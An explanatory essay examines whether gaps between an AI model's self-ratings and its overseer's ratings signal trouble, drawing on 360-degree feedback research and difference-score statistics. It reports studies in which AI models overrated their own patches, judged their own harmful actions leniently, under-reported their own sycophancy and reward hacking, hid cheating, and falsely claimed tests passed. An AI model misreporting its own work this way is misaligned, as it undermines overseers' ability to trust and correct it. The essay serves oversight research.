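# Gaps between a model's self-assessment and its overseer's judgment as a warning signal

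## What is being compared when a model and its overseer rate the same work?

An AI model can rate its own output, and its overseer (whoever is responsible for judging the model from outside) can get a second rating of the same output from someone or something else. The gap is the difference between the two ratings. If the model's own rating is persistently higher, that might be a warning that the model misjudges its ability, flatters its users or hides part of what it did, but the second rating might also be wrong.

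The idea comes from multi-rater (360-degree) feedback, in which an organisation compares an employee's self-rating with ratings from superiors, peers and subordinates. *Emotional intelligence and the Occupational Personality Questionnaire (OPQ)* notes that managers tend to rate themselves more favourably than their colleagues rate them. The evidence on whether such disagreement between human raters predicts trouble is mixed.

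Suppose a software team asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix a function that crashes on certain dates. The agent writes a patch (a change to the code), runs a few tests of its own, reports that the patch is correct and rates it 9 out of 10. A grader reads the same patch and rates it 4. The team can't tell which rating to believe until it runs hidden tests that neither the agent nor the grader has seen.

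Those numbers are invented, but real cases look similar. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then had separate sessions of the same models estimate the chance that each patch was right. One patch that failed was supposed to make a new identifier appear in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. A session told to review the patch gave it an 85% chance of success. Another session, told to look for bugs, found that a later step in the program would still drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

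### Four kinds of self-assessment

A self-assessment is any rating, confidence, prediction or report that a model gives about its own output, conduct or tendencies. Researchers have collected four kinds, and the differences between them matter when anyone calculates the gap between a self-assessment and an overseer's judgment.

Confidence in an answer is a probability, so it can be compared with how often the model succeeds. Calibration is the match between the two. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them are right. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, sessions of GPT-5.2-Codex gave the model's patches a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of them passed.

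A quality score, like the 9 out of 10 in the opening case, has no such anchor. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches from 0 to 10, then ran tests on the patches. The tests show which patches pass, but not what a 7 should mean. Two raters who judge a patch the same way can still score it several points apart if they use the scale differently.

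Models can also report having broken a rule. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour as they worked, while GPT-5 read each whole session and decided whether there was anything to report. The misbehaviours included sycophancy, which is telling people what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and reward hacking, which is scoring well on the rewarded measure without doing the task as intended. To test for sycophancy, they attached a hint to a maths or science problem and checked whether it swayed the answer. In the reward hacking test, the hint looked like a leaked document. When use of the tool was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 flagged. Each rating is yes or no, so a gap is a case in which GPT-5 found misbehaviour and the model reported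 none.

The fourth kind is a prediction of the model's own future behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models misbehaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict those rates. Asked how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every school and university subject on the list. A lower predicted rate of misbehaviour is a more favourable self-assessment, so an analyst has to reverse the sign of the gap. A positive gap then means the same as it does for the other kinds, that the model rates itself more favourably than the grader does.

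### Graders and the criterion

The grader may be a person, an automated test or a model grader (a language model that reads the work and rates it). In its guidance for developers, Anthropic calls grading by code the fastest and most reliable method. But it only works when a programmer can specify the right outcome in advance, which isn't possible for much of what overseers care about.

Tests can also serve as the criterion, which is the best available measure of the truth, obtained independently of both ratings. The hidden tests in the opening case are useful because they are independent in this way. The agent's own tests would not work as the criterion, because the agent kept revising the patch until they passed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its audit of 39 benchmarks and evaluations on this distinction between checks that a system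 sees while it works and evidence held back for the end. It describes one older testing setup in which a repaired copy of the PHP interpreter, the program under test, was used in judging its own tests.

A model's claims about its conduct are more often checked against a log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares coding agents' final messages with the record of the commands they ran, and counts the runs in which an agent claimed that the tests passed when it had run none.

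Even the best available check can be wrong in either direction. A test suite covers only some of what a program should do, so a wrong patch can pass. A test can also require a detail that the instructions never mentioned, so a good patch can fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Broken tasks would not fully explain GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfidence. Even if the tests had rejected a correct patch on every broken task in the sample, the model's success rate would rise only from 35% to about 65%, still below the 73% it predicted.

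How often the criterion fails depends heavily on which problems are checked. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports flawed tests in at least 59.4% of the problems OpenAI audited from that older benchmark. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, software maintainers found valid patches wrongly failed on only 1 of 27 problems from the same benchmark. But OpenAI had selected problems that models often failed, and METR's came from three software projects. An overseer who checks only contested cases also has a selected sample, and may find the criterion less reliable there than its reputation suggests.

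### The identity behind every gap

Let S be the model's self-assessment, O the grader's rating and T the criterion, all on one scale where higher is better. Then:

S − O = (S − T) + (T − O)

The identity holds for any three numbers, because T cancels. The term S − T is the model's error. The term T − O is the grader's error with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the grader is too harsh. An overseer who doesn't know T can see only their sum, S − O.

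In the opening case S is 9, O is 4 and the gap is 5. Suppose the hidden suite contains ten checks, worth a point each. If the patch passes four, the model's error is 5 and the grader's is zero, perhaps because the agent's own tests covered only dates that had never caused a crash. If the patch passes nine, the whole gap is the grader's error, perhaps because the grader had one fix in mind and marked down another that works just as well. That is an easy mistake to make. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' code.

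| Hidden-test result (T) | Model's error (S − T) | Grader's harshness (T − O) | Gap (S − O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| 10 | −1 | 6 | 5 |

The last two rows are what an all-or-nothing benchmark would give, and they show that the grader can err in the model's favour too. In the OpenLibrary case, the estimates were 85 and 25 and the correct value was 0. The gap of 60 was smaller than the optimistic session's error of 85 because the bug-hunting session was also too generous.

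If the model and the grader both overrate a bad patch by five points, the gap between their scores is zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyzes the same problem for panels of model judges. An error that all the judges share doesn't show up in their disagreement, and it can't be identified from their scores without some outside reference. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar. When their three models predicted success or failure before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

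Psychologists face a similar ambiguity. *Self‐enhancement and physical health*, a meta-analysis, describes a line of research that compares people's views of themselves with "peer assessments, expert assessments or scores on objective tests". A comparison with peers gives S − O, while a comparison with a good test approximates S − T, so a result about one may not hold for the other. Subtracting ratings also creates statistical problems in either case.

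### What can produce a positive gap

There are at least six causes: ignorance, a favourable bias, concealment, grader error, different standards and different information.

Ignorance may be the most common reason for a gap between a model's rating of its work and its overseer's. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in successive stages, without telling them whether the earlier stages had passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. An agent in that position can rate its work highly without anything in its own record contradicting the rating.

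A model with a favourable bias can judge work correctly but doesn't do so when the work is its own. Khullar and colleagues kept the action fixed and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 when the leak appeared in a user's message, and 0 when it appeared as the model's own earlier action. Khullar and colleagues use the term "self-attribution bias" for rating an action more favourably because the conversation presents it as the model's own.

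A model conceals something when it withholds or misreports what it has represented as true of its own conduct. To establish concealment, a researcher needs evidence of both what the model represented and what it told the user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on a task. In 34% of them, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The study labels an episode "knew and did not disclose" only if the agent's reasoning recognised a conflict with the instructions and its final report omitted or misrepresented that conflict. For some models, only the provider's summary of the reasoning was available, so the counts based on it are minimums. The gap between a model's self-rating and its overseer's rating can't establish concealment on its own, because an agent that hides its cheating and a careless one that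 never saw the problem can both rate their work a 9.

One kind of grader error is inconsistency. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had model judges look for the mistake in each of 20 agent runs, three times per run. The most consistent judge gave the same answer all three times on 18 runs, while the least consistent did so on 5.

Sometimes neither rater has made a mistake. METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the automated tests, and estimated that the maintainers would turn away roughly half of them, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may have changed since. Some had bugs, but others worked and were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. An agent that rates whether a patch works and a maintainer who rates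 whether to accept it are answering different questions, and each question has its own criterion. Call these T₁ and T₂. The identity then needs another term:

S − O = (S − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + (T₂ − O)

If the patch deserves a 9 as working code and a 4 as a contribution to the project, two flawless raters would produce the gap in the opening case by each rating a different one of these.

The model and its overseer may also have seen different evidence. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent working in business-management software. The software immediately returned an error message for a malformed command but usually returned none for a poor business decision. In one run, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge. The agent almost always reported success, and the researchers found the bad outcomes only by running a separate check.

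Researchers in child psychology now treat some disagreements of this sort as informative. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (Charamut, Racz et al., 2022) gives an average correlation of only 0.28 between different people's reports on the same young person's mental health. When a parent reports disruptive behaviour and a teacher doesn't, the child is likely to be disruptive with parents but not with other adults, a difference that averaging the two reports would hide.

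### One disagreement and many

A single five-point gap is weak evidence of anything. METR also gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so we can learn little about a patch from one rejection.

Over many pieces of work the errors that fall randomly on either side tend to cancel, and what remains is a lean. Blandfort and Pawar measure the lean in self-predictions with a signed bias, the average of prediction minus measured rate:

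bias = (1/C) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

Here C is the number of conditions tested, ŷᵢ the rate the model predicted for condition i and yᵢ the rate the researchers measured. A model that is 30 points too high on one condition and 30 too low on the next has large errors but no bias. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about their own behaviour, the bias was −0.19. The predictions were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates, a systematic disagreement that flattered the models.

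Asking a model to rate the same work again removes only the random error in its self-assessment. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found coding agents submitting the same wrong fix on repeated attempts, so consistent self-assessments may repeat a mistake.

A steady average gap between a model's self-ratings and a grader's ratings does not show which of them is biased. The gap equals the model's error minus the grader's error, for averages as well as single ratings, so a three-point gap fits a lenient model or a severe grader equally well. An overseer can separate the two errors only by checking at least a sample of the work against the criterion that both ratings are meant to estimate. Suppose that on 50 patches the self-ratings average 8, the grader's ratings 5 and the hidden tests 5.5. Then the model's leniency accounts for 2.5 points of the gap and the grader's severity for half a point. These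 averages still do not identify which of the 50 patches are bad.

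## Does disagreement between self-ratings and others' ratings predict trouble in people?

Studies of managers have often found worse outcomes among those who rate themselves more highly than their colleagues rate them. But the colleagues' low ratings may account for much of this on their own, since a manager whom everyone else rates poorly is likely to be in trouble whatever the self-rating. An overseer using the gap as a warning about a model faces the same problem, because the model's self-rating adds nothing if the grader's low score predicts trouble just as well alone.

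### How organisations collect the ratings

In multi-rater feedback, a manager and the manager's superior, peers and direct reports usually answer the same questionnaire about the manager's behaviour. Some organisations also ask customers. Peers and direct reports normally answer anonymously, and the manager sees an average for each group. A coach or personnel specialist then goes through the results with the manager. *Self-other agreement and leader effectiveness*, a doctoral dissertation (Riester, 2010), cites a survey of 20 organisations that typically had four to six raters in each group, in which 90% of the feedback contrasted others' ratings with the manager's own.

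Most organisations use the ratings to train managers, not to decide on pay or promotion. Riester cites research in which up to 40% of raters changed their answers when the organisation would use them for evaluation, so a gap between self-ratings and others' ratings may not mean the same thing in a training course as in a pay review.

Researchers often treat a small gap between a manager's self-rating and others' ratings as a sign of self-awareness. The simplest analysis sorts managers into three groups. Over-raters rate themselves higher than others rate them, under-raters rate themselves lower, and the rest are in agreement. A manager and their colleagues may agree that the manager is bad at the job, so many studies split the last group into "in-agreement/good", where both ratings are high, and "in-agreement/poor", where both are low.

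### How common disagreement is

Self-ratings normally disagree with others' ratings. Heidemeier and Moser (2009), in *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, pooled 115 samples covering 37,752 people. The correlation between people's ratings of their own job performance and their supervisors' ratings was only 0.22, or 0.34 after correction for measurement error. In Western samples, self-ratings averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than supervisors' ratings.

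Self-ratings and supervisors' ratings have a correlation of 0.22, which measures how closely they match but can't show whether a mismatch predicts anything. In *Does What Others Can(not) See Really Matter*, Loignon, Fleenor and colleagues (2024) mistakenly cite this figure as the correlation between self–supervisor agreement and job performance, which would make it evidence that agreement predicts success.

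Suppose both sets of ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread, and a researcher counts people as in agreement when their two ratings are within half a standard deviation of each other. With a correlation of 0.22 and self-ratings 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, about 44% of people would be over-raters, 26% under-raters and 30% in agreement. Because the over-rater label would fit so many people, it can't by itself be much of a warning about something as uncommon as losing one's job.

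The direction of the gap also depends on which behaviour is rated. *Seeing eye to eye* (Lee and Carpenter, 2018), a meta-analysis of leadership ratings, found that leaders rated themselves higher than observers did on behaviour towards people, but about the same or lower on task-oriented behaviour such as organising work. The same manager could therefore be an over-rater on one questionnaire and an under-rater on another.

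### The evidence that over-raters do worse

*Self–Other Agreement in Empowering Leadership* (Amundsen and Martinsen, 2014) collects from earlier work several plausible reasons why an inflated self-view would cause trouble. People who overrate themselves may ignore criticism that contradicts their self-view, so they don't improve. They may also take on unrealistic tasks or come across as arrogant.

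*Does Self‐Other Agreement on Leadership Perceptions Moderate the Validity of Leadership* (Atwater and Yammarino, 1992) examined whether agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings affects the accuracy of predictions about leadership and performance. Later researchers often cite the paper for the view that leaders who see themselves as others see them are more effective. A 1997 study that Riester describes gives this view some support. It compared high-performing managers with average ones and found that the high performers' self-ratings were closer to their direct reports' ratings. The data could not show whether self-awareness had made these managers good at their jobs or had come with success.

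*Self-Other Agreement* (Atwater, Ostroff and colleagues, 1998) found that managers' effectiveness was related to both their self-ratings and others' ratings of them, and that the result depended on how high the ratings were as well as on which was higher. The study used polynomial regression, which keeps the two ratings as separate predictors and allows their relationship with effectiveness to curve. According to Riester, the most effective managers were those who rated themselves lower than others did and those whose high self-ratings matched others' ratings. The least effective were those who gave themselves moderate ratings and received low ones from subordinates.

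Amundsen and Martinsen point out that over-rating was a bad sign in only part of these results. Among managers whom others rated highly, those who rated themselves even higher got better ratings from their supervisors.

*Understanding Self-Other Agreement* (Ostroff, Atwater and Feinberg, 2004), the largest of these studies, covered 3,217 managers in 527 organisations. Agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings was related to managers' performance, pay and rank, but the pattern differed among the three.

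Derailment happens when a promising leader's career stalls below the expected level or the leader is demoted or fired. Yii Tang, Dai and De Meuse (2013), in *Assessing leadership derailment factors in 360° feedback*, analysed archived feedback (N = 523) on negative characteristics that can lead to derailment. Managers who scored themselves lower on these faults than their colleagues did were over-raters, because a low score is favourable. Their bosses considered them less effective than managers who scored themselves higher than their colleagues did.

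Braddy, Gooty and colleagues (2014), in *Leader behaviors and career derailment potential*, used three statistical methods to examine ratings of ordinary leadership behaviour. Derailment potential was lowest when managers rated themselves lower than others did, or when both ratings were high. Peers' ratings usually contributed most to the prediction, and self-ratings contributed least.

Cullen, Gentry and Yammarino (2015), in *Biased Self‐Perception Tendencies*, found that bosses in Taiwan, China and South Korea thought people who over-rated themselves were more likely to derail. In the United States, over-rating was unrelated to derailment.

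The outcomes in these three studies were judgments about managers, not records of who was later dismissed. Studying people who have already derailed avoids that problem. *Leader Derailment* asked business-school deans about direct reports who had started as high-potential leaders and then failed. Self-defeating behaviours that involved other people were strongly associated with derailment, while those that involved only the leader were less so. This finding is about behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a gap in ratings would have given early warning.

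### Why under-raters look so good

Under-raters, managers who rate themselves lower than others rate them, often do as well as or better than managers whose self-ratings agree with others' ratings. This would be surprising if self-awareness were what mattered. Bratton, Dodd and Brown (2011), in *The Impact of Emotional Intelligence on Accuracy of Self‐awareness and Leadership Performance*, studied 146 managers and 1,314 subordinates at a large technology company. Subordinates rated under-raters' leadership higher than that of any other group.

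Part of that result comes from how the groups are defined. Managers count as under-raters only if followers rate them higher than they rate themselves, so under-raters will tend to have high follower ratings.

Amundsen and Martinsen avoided this circularity when they measured the effectiveness of Norwegian municipal leaders. Subordinates rated how far each leader shared power and encouraged independence, while the leader's superior rated effectiveness. The superiors still considered under-raters more effective, although the analysis covered only 46 leaders.

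Researchers have suggested that these results arise because under-raters set high standards and work hard to meet them, or because people like modesty. Both explanations may be true, but sorting people into over-raters and under-raters can produce the same pattern even if self-ratings have no effect.

To see how, suppose that performance equals the colleagues' rating, whatever the self-rating, and that every combination of the two ratings from 1 to 5 occurs once. The groups then come out as follows:

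| Group | Number of combinations | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| In agreement at 4 or 5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Under-raters | 10 | 4.0 |
| In agreement at 3 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Over-raters | 10 | 2.0 |
| In agreement at 1 or 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Leaving out the middle row, this is the order that Amundsen and Martinsen predicted from earlier theory and findings: in-agreement/good leaders first, then under-raters, over-raters and in-agreement/poor leaders. Here the order appears even though the self-ratings are pure noise. Over-raters do badly because people can only be over-raters if their colleagues rated them below 5, and most were rated much lower than that.

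The same reasoning reconciles two seemingly conflicting findings by Braddy and colleagues, that self-ratings matter least and that under-raters have some of the lowest potential for derailment. A manager can only be an under-rater if others' ratings are fairly high. To show that self-ratings matter, a researcher has to compare people whose colleagues rate them equally but who rate themselves differently.

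Evidence that over-raters benefit most from feedback has a similar problem. Riester describes two studies in which subordinates rated over-rating managers higher after those managers saw their results. In one, a study of student leaders at the US Naval Academy, over-raters also lowered their self-ratings, while leaders whose self-ratings matched their subordinates' ratings did not change their behaviour. Feedback may well have helped, but over-raters are people whose subordinates first rated them lower than they rated themselves. Some of those first ratings were low by chance and would tend to rise the second time even if nobody had changed.

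### Does the warning come from the disagreement or from the low rating?

In another dissertation, *Patterns of Multisource Performance Ratings*, Bynum (2010) tried to separate disagreement between raters from the level of their ratings. Bynum used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of scores, on the ratings managers received from supervisors, peers and subordinates. The analysis produced five to seven groups, depending on which part of the job was rated. Most of the groups differed in how high the ratings were. Only a few managers had a pattern in which one kind of rater disagreed systematically with another.

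The groups also differed in their potential for derailment and their overall effectiveness, but most of these differences came from the level of the ratings rather than from disagreement. This is only indirect evidence about over-raters, because Bynum left self-ratings out of the groups and the disagreement was between different sets of observers.

Loignon and colleagues studied 491 senior executives who attended a five-day leadership programme between 2019 and 2023. Before the programme, the executives rated themselves, and 4,661 superiors, peers, direct reports and board members rated them. The researchers used three scales from the questionnaire: cooperation with others ("forging synergy"), a focus on results, and understanding of the business.

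Their statistical model divides these ratings into parts that are uncorrelated with one another. Three of the parts bear on the gap:

- Arena is the view that the executive and the observers share. The model anchors it to the superior's rating.
- Reputation is what the other observers have in common beyond Arena. It includes things that colleagues notice and the executive doesn't, as well as any bias the colleagues share.
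- Identity is what remains in the self-rating after the shared view has been removed. It may be an inflated self-image, or it may be something true that only the executive knows.

The model also separates out what is specific to direct reports, to peers and to board members. An executive with high Identity and low Reputation would look like an over-rater in the older studies. Loignon and colleagues separated Identity from Reputation, so they could test whether the executive's extra confidence or the colleagues' poor opinion predicted the outcome.

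They compared the parts with four outcomes. Executives and their teams rated their division's performance and the team's psychological safety, which is how safe people feel to take risks and speak up. Team members also said whom they saw as leading them, a measure of informal leadership, and the executives reported their own well-being.

The table gives the range of coefficients across the three scales. A coefficient of 0.4 means that executives one standard deviation higher on that part were, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

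| Outcome | Arena | Reputation | Identity | Direct reports' separate view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division performance | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.22 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.03 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Psychological safety | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.41 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0.24 to 0.39 |
| Informal leadership | −0.08 to −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.14 | −0.12 to −0.05 | −0.03 to 0.20 |
| Well-being | 0.07 to 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.06 | 0.12 to 0.23 | −0.07 to 0.06 |

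The colleagues' shared view (Reputation) was a useful predictor of division performance on all three scales, but the executive's surplus (Identity) was not. Because the parts are uncorrelated, the square of each coefficient gives the share of the variation it explains. On the cooperation scale, Reputation explained about 18% of the variation in division performance and Identity explained about 0.1%.

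Loignon and colleagues expected Identity to be associated with lower effectiveness, as the theory about over-raters implies. They found only a weak association, and only for informal leadership. The clearest coefficients were −0.12 and −0.11, close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. They estimated 72 coefficients, so on average three or four would pass that threshold by chance even if there were no real associations.

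They had also expected high Reputation to be a bad sign because it reveals a blind spot. Instead, it was associated with better performance and greater psychological safety. Whether the executives had overlooked something good or bad about themselves seems to have mattered more than the fact that they had overlooked it.

A gap could predict poor performance even if the self-rating contributes nothing. The gap grows when Identity rises or Reputation falls. If only Reputation is related to performance, the gap will still be related to performance, but less closely than Reputation alone, because the gap also varies with Identity.

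The result doesn't rule out every kind of harm from over-rating. The statistical model assumes that each extra unit of self-regard has the same effect, so it could miss trouble that appears only in extreme cases, or only in executives whom others already rate badly. Atwater and colleagues' 1998 results suggest that the effect of a high self-rating may depend on how others rate the person.

### Who supplied the outcome

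Loignon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the direct reports who rated an executive's leadership probably also rated the executive's division. Someone who likes the boss may give good marks to both, which would strengthen the relationship between the two ratings without showing that the boss is effective.

This suspicion applies to the whole table. Direct reports' separate view had its largest coefficients for division performance and psychological safety, which team members rated. Identity had its largest coefficients for well-being, which the executives reported themselves. A cheerful executive might give high self-ratings and also report high well-being. A confident self-image might also improve well-being, and the data can't separate these explanations.

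Shared raters are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a relationship between Identity and division performance. The executives helped rate their own divisions, so any overlap in raters should have raised that coefficient. But teams averaged about seven members, so each executive's answer carried little weight.

In Amundsen and Martinsen's study, subordinates of over-raters were less satisfied with their jobs and more inclined to leave. But the same subordinates had given the low leadership ratings that made their bosses over-raters, so their unhappiness could explain both the low ratings and the job attitudes. The finding about effectiveness doesn't have this weakness, because the leaders' superiors rated effectiveness.

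Few of these studies had an objective check like the hidden tests that can show whether a coding agent's patch works. Most used one person's opinion to check another's. Loignon and colleagues call for studies with objective measures and repeated observations over time. Until researchers have more of both, the evidence that colleagues' ratings predict better than self-ratings will partly reflect colleagues' agreement with their own judgments.

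### Culture, personality and the meaning of a gap

Even a real relationship between over-rating and trouble may not hold everywhere. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the over-raters in Taiwan, China and South Korea were breaking a norm of modesty. But bosses there also considered managers who rated themselves far lower than others rated them more likely to derail, while in the United States there was some evidence of the reverse. Only managers with small gaps and high ratings did well in both settings.

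The gaps vary between countries too. Atwater, Wang and colleagues (2009) studied 21 countries in *Are cultural characteristics associated with the relationship between self*. They found that self-ratings tracked the ratings of peers and subordinates more closely in countries that score high on assertiveness and in countries where people accept large differences in power. In individualistic countries, self-ratings, peer ratings and subordinate ratings were all more lenient. A gap that is ordinary in one country may therefore be unusual in another, and a single threshold would flag people partly by nationality.

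Personality and gender also affect how closely self-ratings match others' ratings. In *Effects of Personality and Gender on Self-Other Agreement in Ratings of Leadership*, McKee, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that more conscientious leaders agreed less with the people rating them. Agreement was higher for more agreeable leaders, more neurotic leaders, and women. The researchers conclude that a gap may reflect the kind of person being asked and not simply a lack of self-awareness. Employers generally look for conscientiousness, so its link to lower agreement makes it harder to treat disagreement as a warning.

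Leaders and their followers also see different things. McKee and colleagues point out that followers may not see much of a leader's planning, while the leader may not know whether people find them warm or supportive. The leader's self-rating might be the better one for planning.

Fleenor, Smither and colleagues (2010) reviewed the field in *Self-Other Rating Agreement in Leadership* and attributed some of the conflicting findings to the variety of ways researchers measure agreement. Earlier studies mostly used correlations, differences between self-ratings and others' ratings, or categories based on those differences. Many researchers have since switched to methods that keep the two ratings separate, because a single difference doesn't show which rating is related to the outcome.

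## Why can subtracting one rating from another mislead?

When an overseer subtracts a grader's rating from a model's self-assessment, the difference doesn't show how high or low either rating was. A gap of 5 can come from a self-assessment of 9 and a grader's rating of 4, or from a 6 and a 1. As in the studies of managers, an analyst who wants to know which rating predicts trouble has to keep the two separate.

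### Equal and opposite weights

Suppose an overseer wants to predict Y, the number of hidden tests that a patch fails, from the model's self-assessment S and the grader's rating O. One way is to fit a regression, an equation whose coefficients bring its predictions as close as possible to the outcomes, with the gap as the only predictor:

Y = b₀ + b₁(S − O) + e

Here b₀ is a constant, b₁ is the weight on the gap and e is the remaining error. Multiplying out the bracket gives:

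Y = b₀ + b₁S − b₁O + e

The overseer has now given the two ratings weights of the same size and opposite sign. A one-point rise in S must change the prediction by exactly as much as a one-point fall in O, whatever the data look like. Edwards, in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, a chapter on how well people fit their jobs, recommends treating this as a hypothesis and testing it. The analyst fits an equation with two free weights and checks whether b₂ comes out close to −b₁:

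Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂O + e

The gap can look useful even when all the predictive information comes from one rating. Suppose a grader's rating predicts failures perfectly, so the self-assessment adds nothing to it. If the two ratings have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, the gap has a correlation of 0.45 with failures. That would look respectable in most studies, but the gap explains only 20% of the variation in failures, while the grader's rating explains all of it.

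An analyst can work out the gap's correlation with any outcome without looking at a single gap:

r(gap, Y) = (σ_S × r_SY − σ_O × r_OY) / σ_gap

Each σ is a standard deviation, r_SY is the correlation between the self-assessment and the outcome, and r_OY is the correlation between the grader's rating and the outcome. So the gap can be related to the outcome only if one rating correlates more strongly with the outcome than the other does, or if one rating varies more than the other.

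Laird and De Los Reyes (2013) make this point in *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology* and illustrate it with data from 218 pairs of mothers and adolescents. Most of the adolescents were 11. Mothers and adolescents separately answered questions on five topics, including how often the adolescent broke rules and how much the two argued. The adolescents also reported their own antisocial behaviour and depression. The table gives some of the correlations.

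| Outcome | Topic of the two reports | Mother's report | Adolescent's report | Gap (adolescent − mother) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | Rule-breaking | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Antisocial behaviour | Conflict | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Depression | Rule-breaking | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Depression | Conflict | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

In the top row, the adolescents' reports had a standard deviation of 0.77 and the mothers' 0.60, and the correlation between them was 0.27. Those figures and the two correlations with antisocial behaviour are enough to give the gap's 0.37. A researcher who reported only the gap might conclude that disagreement in the family is a risk factor, when the adolescent's report alone was a much better predictor. (The adolescents' reports had an advantage, because the adolescents also supplied the outcomes.)

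The second row has the opposite problem. Higher reports of conflict from mothers and from adolescents each gave some warning of antisocial behaviour, but subtracting one report from the other removed most of that warning. An overseer could lose a warning in the same way if a model and its grader both gave low ratings to the same bad patch.

### Letting disagreement matter in its own right

Separate weights solve only part of the problem. Perhaps a high self-rating means little when the work is good but is a bad sign when the grader thinks the work is poor. An equation that merely adds the two ratings together can't represent this, because it gives the self-rating the same effect everywhere. Edwards's fuller equation, a polynomial regression, can:

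Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂O + b₃S² + b₄SO + b₅O² + e

The squared terms let the relationship between each rating and the outcome curve. The interaction term, b₄SO, tests whether the effect of one rating depends on the other. The effect of a small rise in S is b₁ + 2b₃S + b₄O. If Y counts failures and b₄ is negative, a high self-rating is a worse sign when the grader's rating is low than when it is high. The analyst needs the squared terms even if the curves are of no interest, because without them a curve in one rating can be mistaken for an interaction between the two.

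Some researchers square the gap because they care about its size and not its direction. Squaring builds in even more assumptions. Since (S − O)² equals S² − 2SO + O², using it as the predictor sets b₁ and b₂ to zero, makes b₃ and b₅ equal, and fixes b₄ at −2b₃. A patch that both raters score 2 therefore gets the same prediction as one that both score 9.

Edwards analyzed data from 358 job seekers, who reported how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted and how satisfied they were with it. They were more satisfied when actual and desired variety were both high than when both were low, and most satisfied when the job offered somewhat more variety than they wanted. Using the squared difference between actual and desired variety would have hidden both results, because it forces satisfaction to peak when the two match and to be equal at every match.

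Laird and De Los Reyes used the fuller equation to test whether gaps were valid predictors. They ran 20 analyses, one for each combination of the five topics, the two outcomes, and the plain or squared gap. For the plain gap to be valid, the mother's and the adolescent's reports would both have to predict the outcome, with opposite signs. They never did, and the squared gap failed its own version of the test every time. In 16 of the 20 analyses, the equation fit significantly worse when its weights were forced into the pattern the gap requires. In the other four, the fit did not get significantly worse, but only because none of the weights involved differed significantly from zero.

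The interaction terms, however, showed that disagreement carried information beyond the two reports. Five of the 18 tested were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Depression was highest among adolescents who reported a lot of rule-breaking while their mothers reported little. Antisocial behaviour was highest among those who said they were well into puberty while their mothers said they weren't.

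The other three interactions involved agreement. For example, antisocial behaviour was also highest when mother and adolescent both reported a lot of rule-breaking. Disagreement about rule-breaking was the worst sign for a different outcome, so no single threshold on the gap would have caught both.

I would put less weight on the five interactions than on the failure of the gaps, since four of them involve squared terms.

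Squaring magnifies extreme values, so a few unusual families can strongly influence the result. *Beyond Difference Scores* (Visser, Pat-el and colleagues, 2024) gives the same warning about polynomial regression. It also reports a misleading gap in a study of 135 adults, whose self-esteem was measured with a questionnaire and a reaction-time test. The gap between the two scores seemed to explain depression and anxiety, but polynomial regression linked both mainly to the questionnaire score.

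### Two conditions for a real effect of the gap

An analyst who only wants to know whether trouble rises with the gap can use a simpler test called condition-based regression analysis. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018, *Enhanced versus simply positive*) developed it to study self-enhancement, which is rating oneself above some measure of the truth. The analyst fits the equation with two free weights and concludes that the outcome rises with the gap only if the weight on the self-rating is positive and the weight on the other measure is negative.

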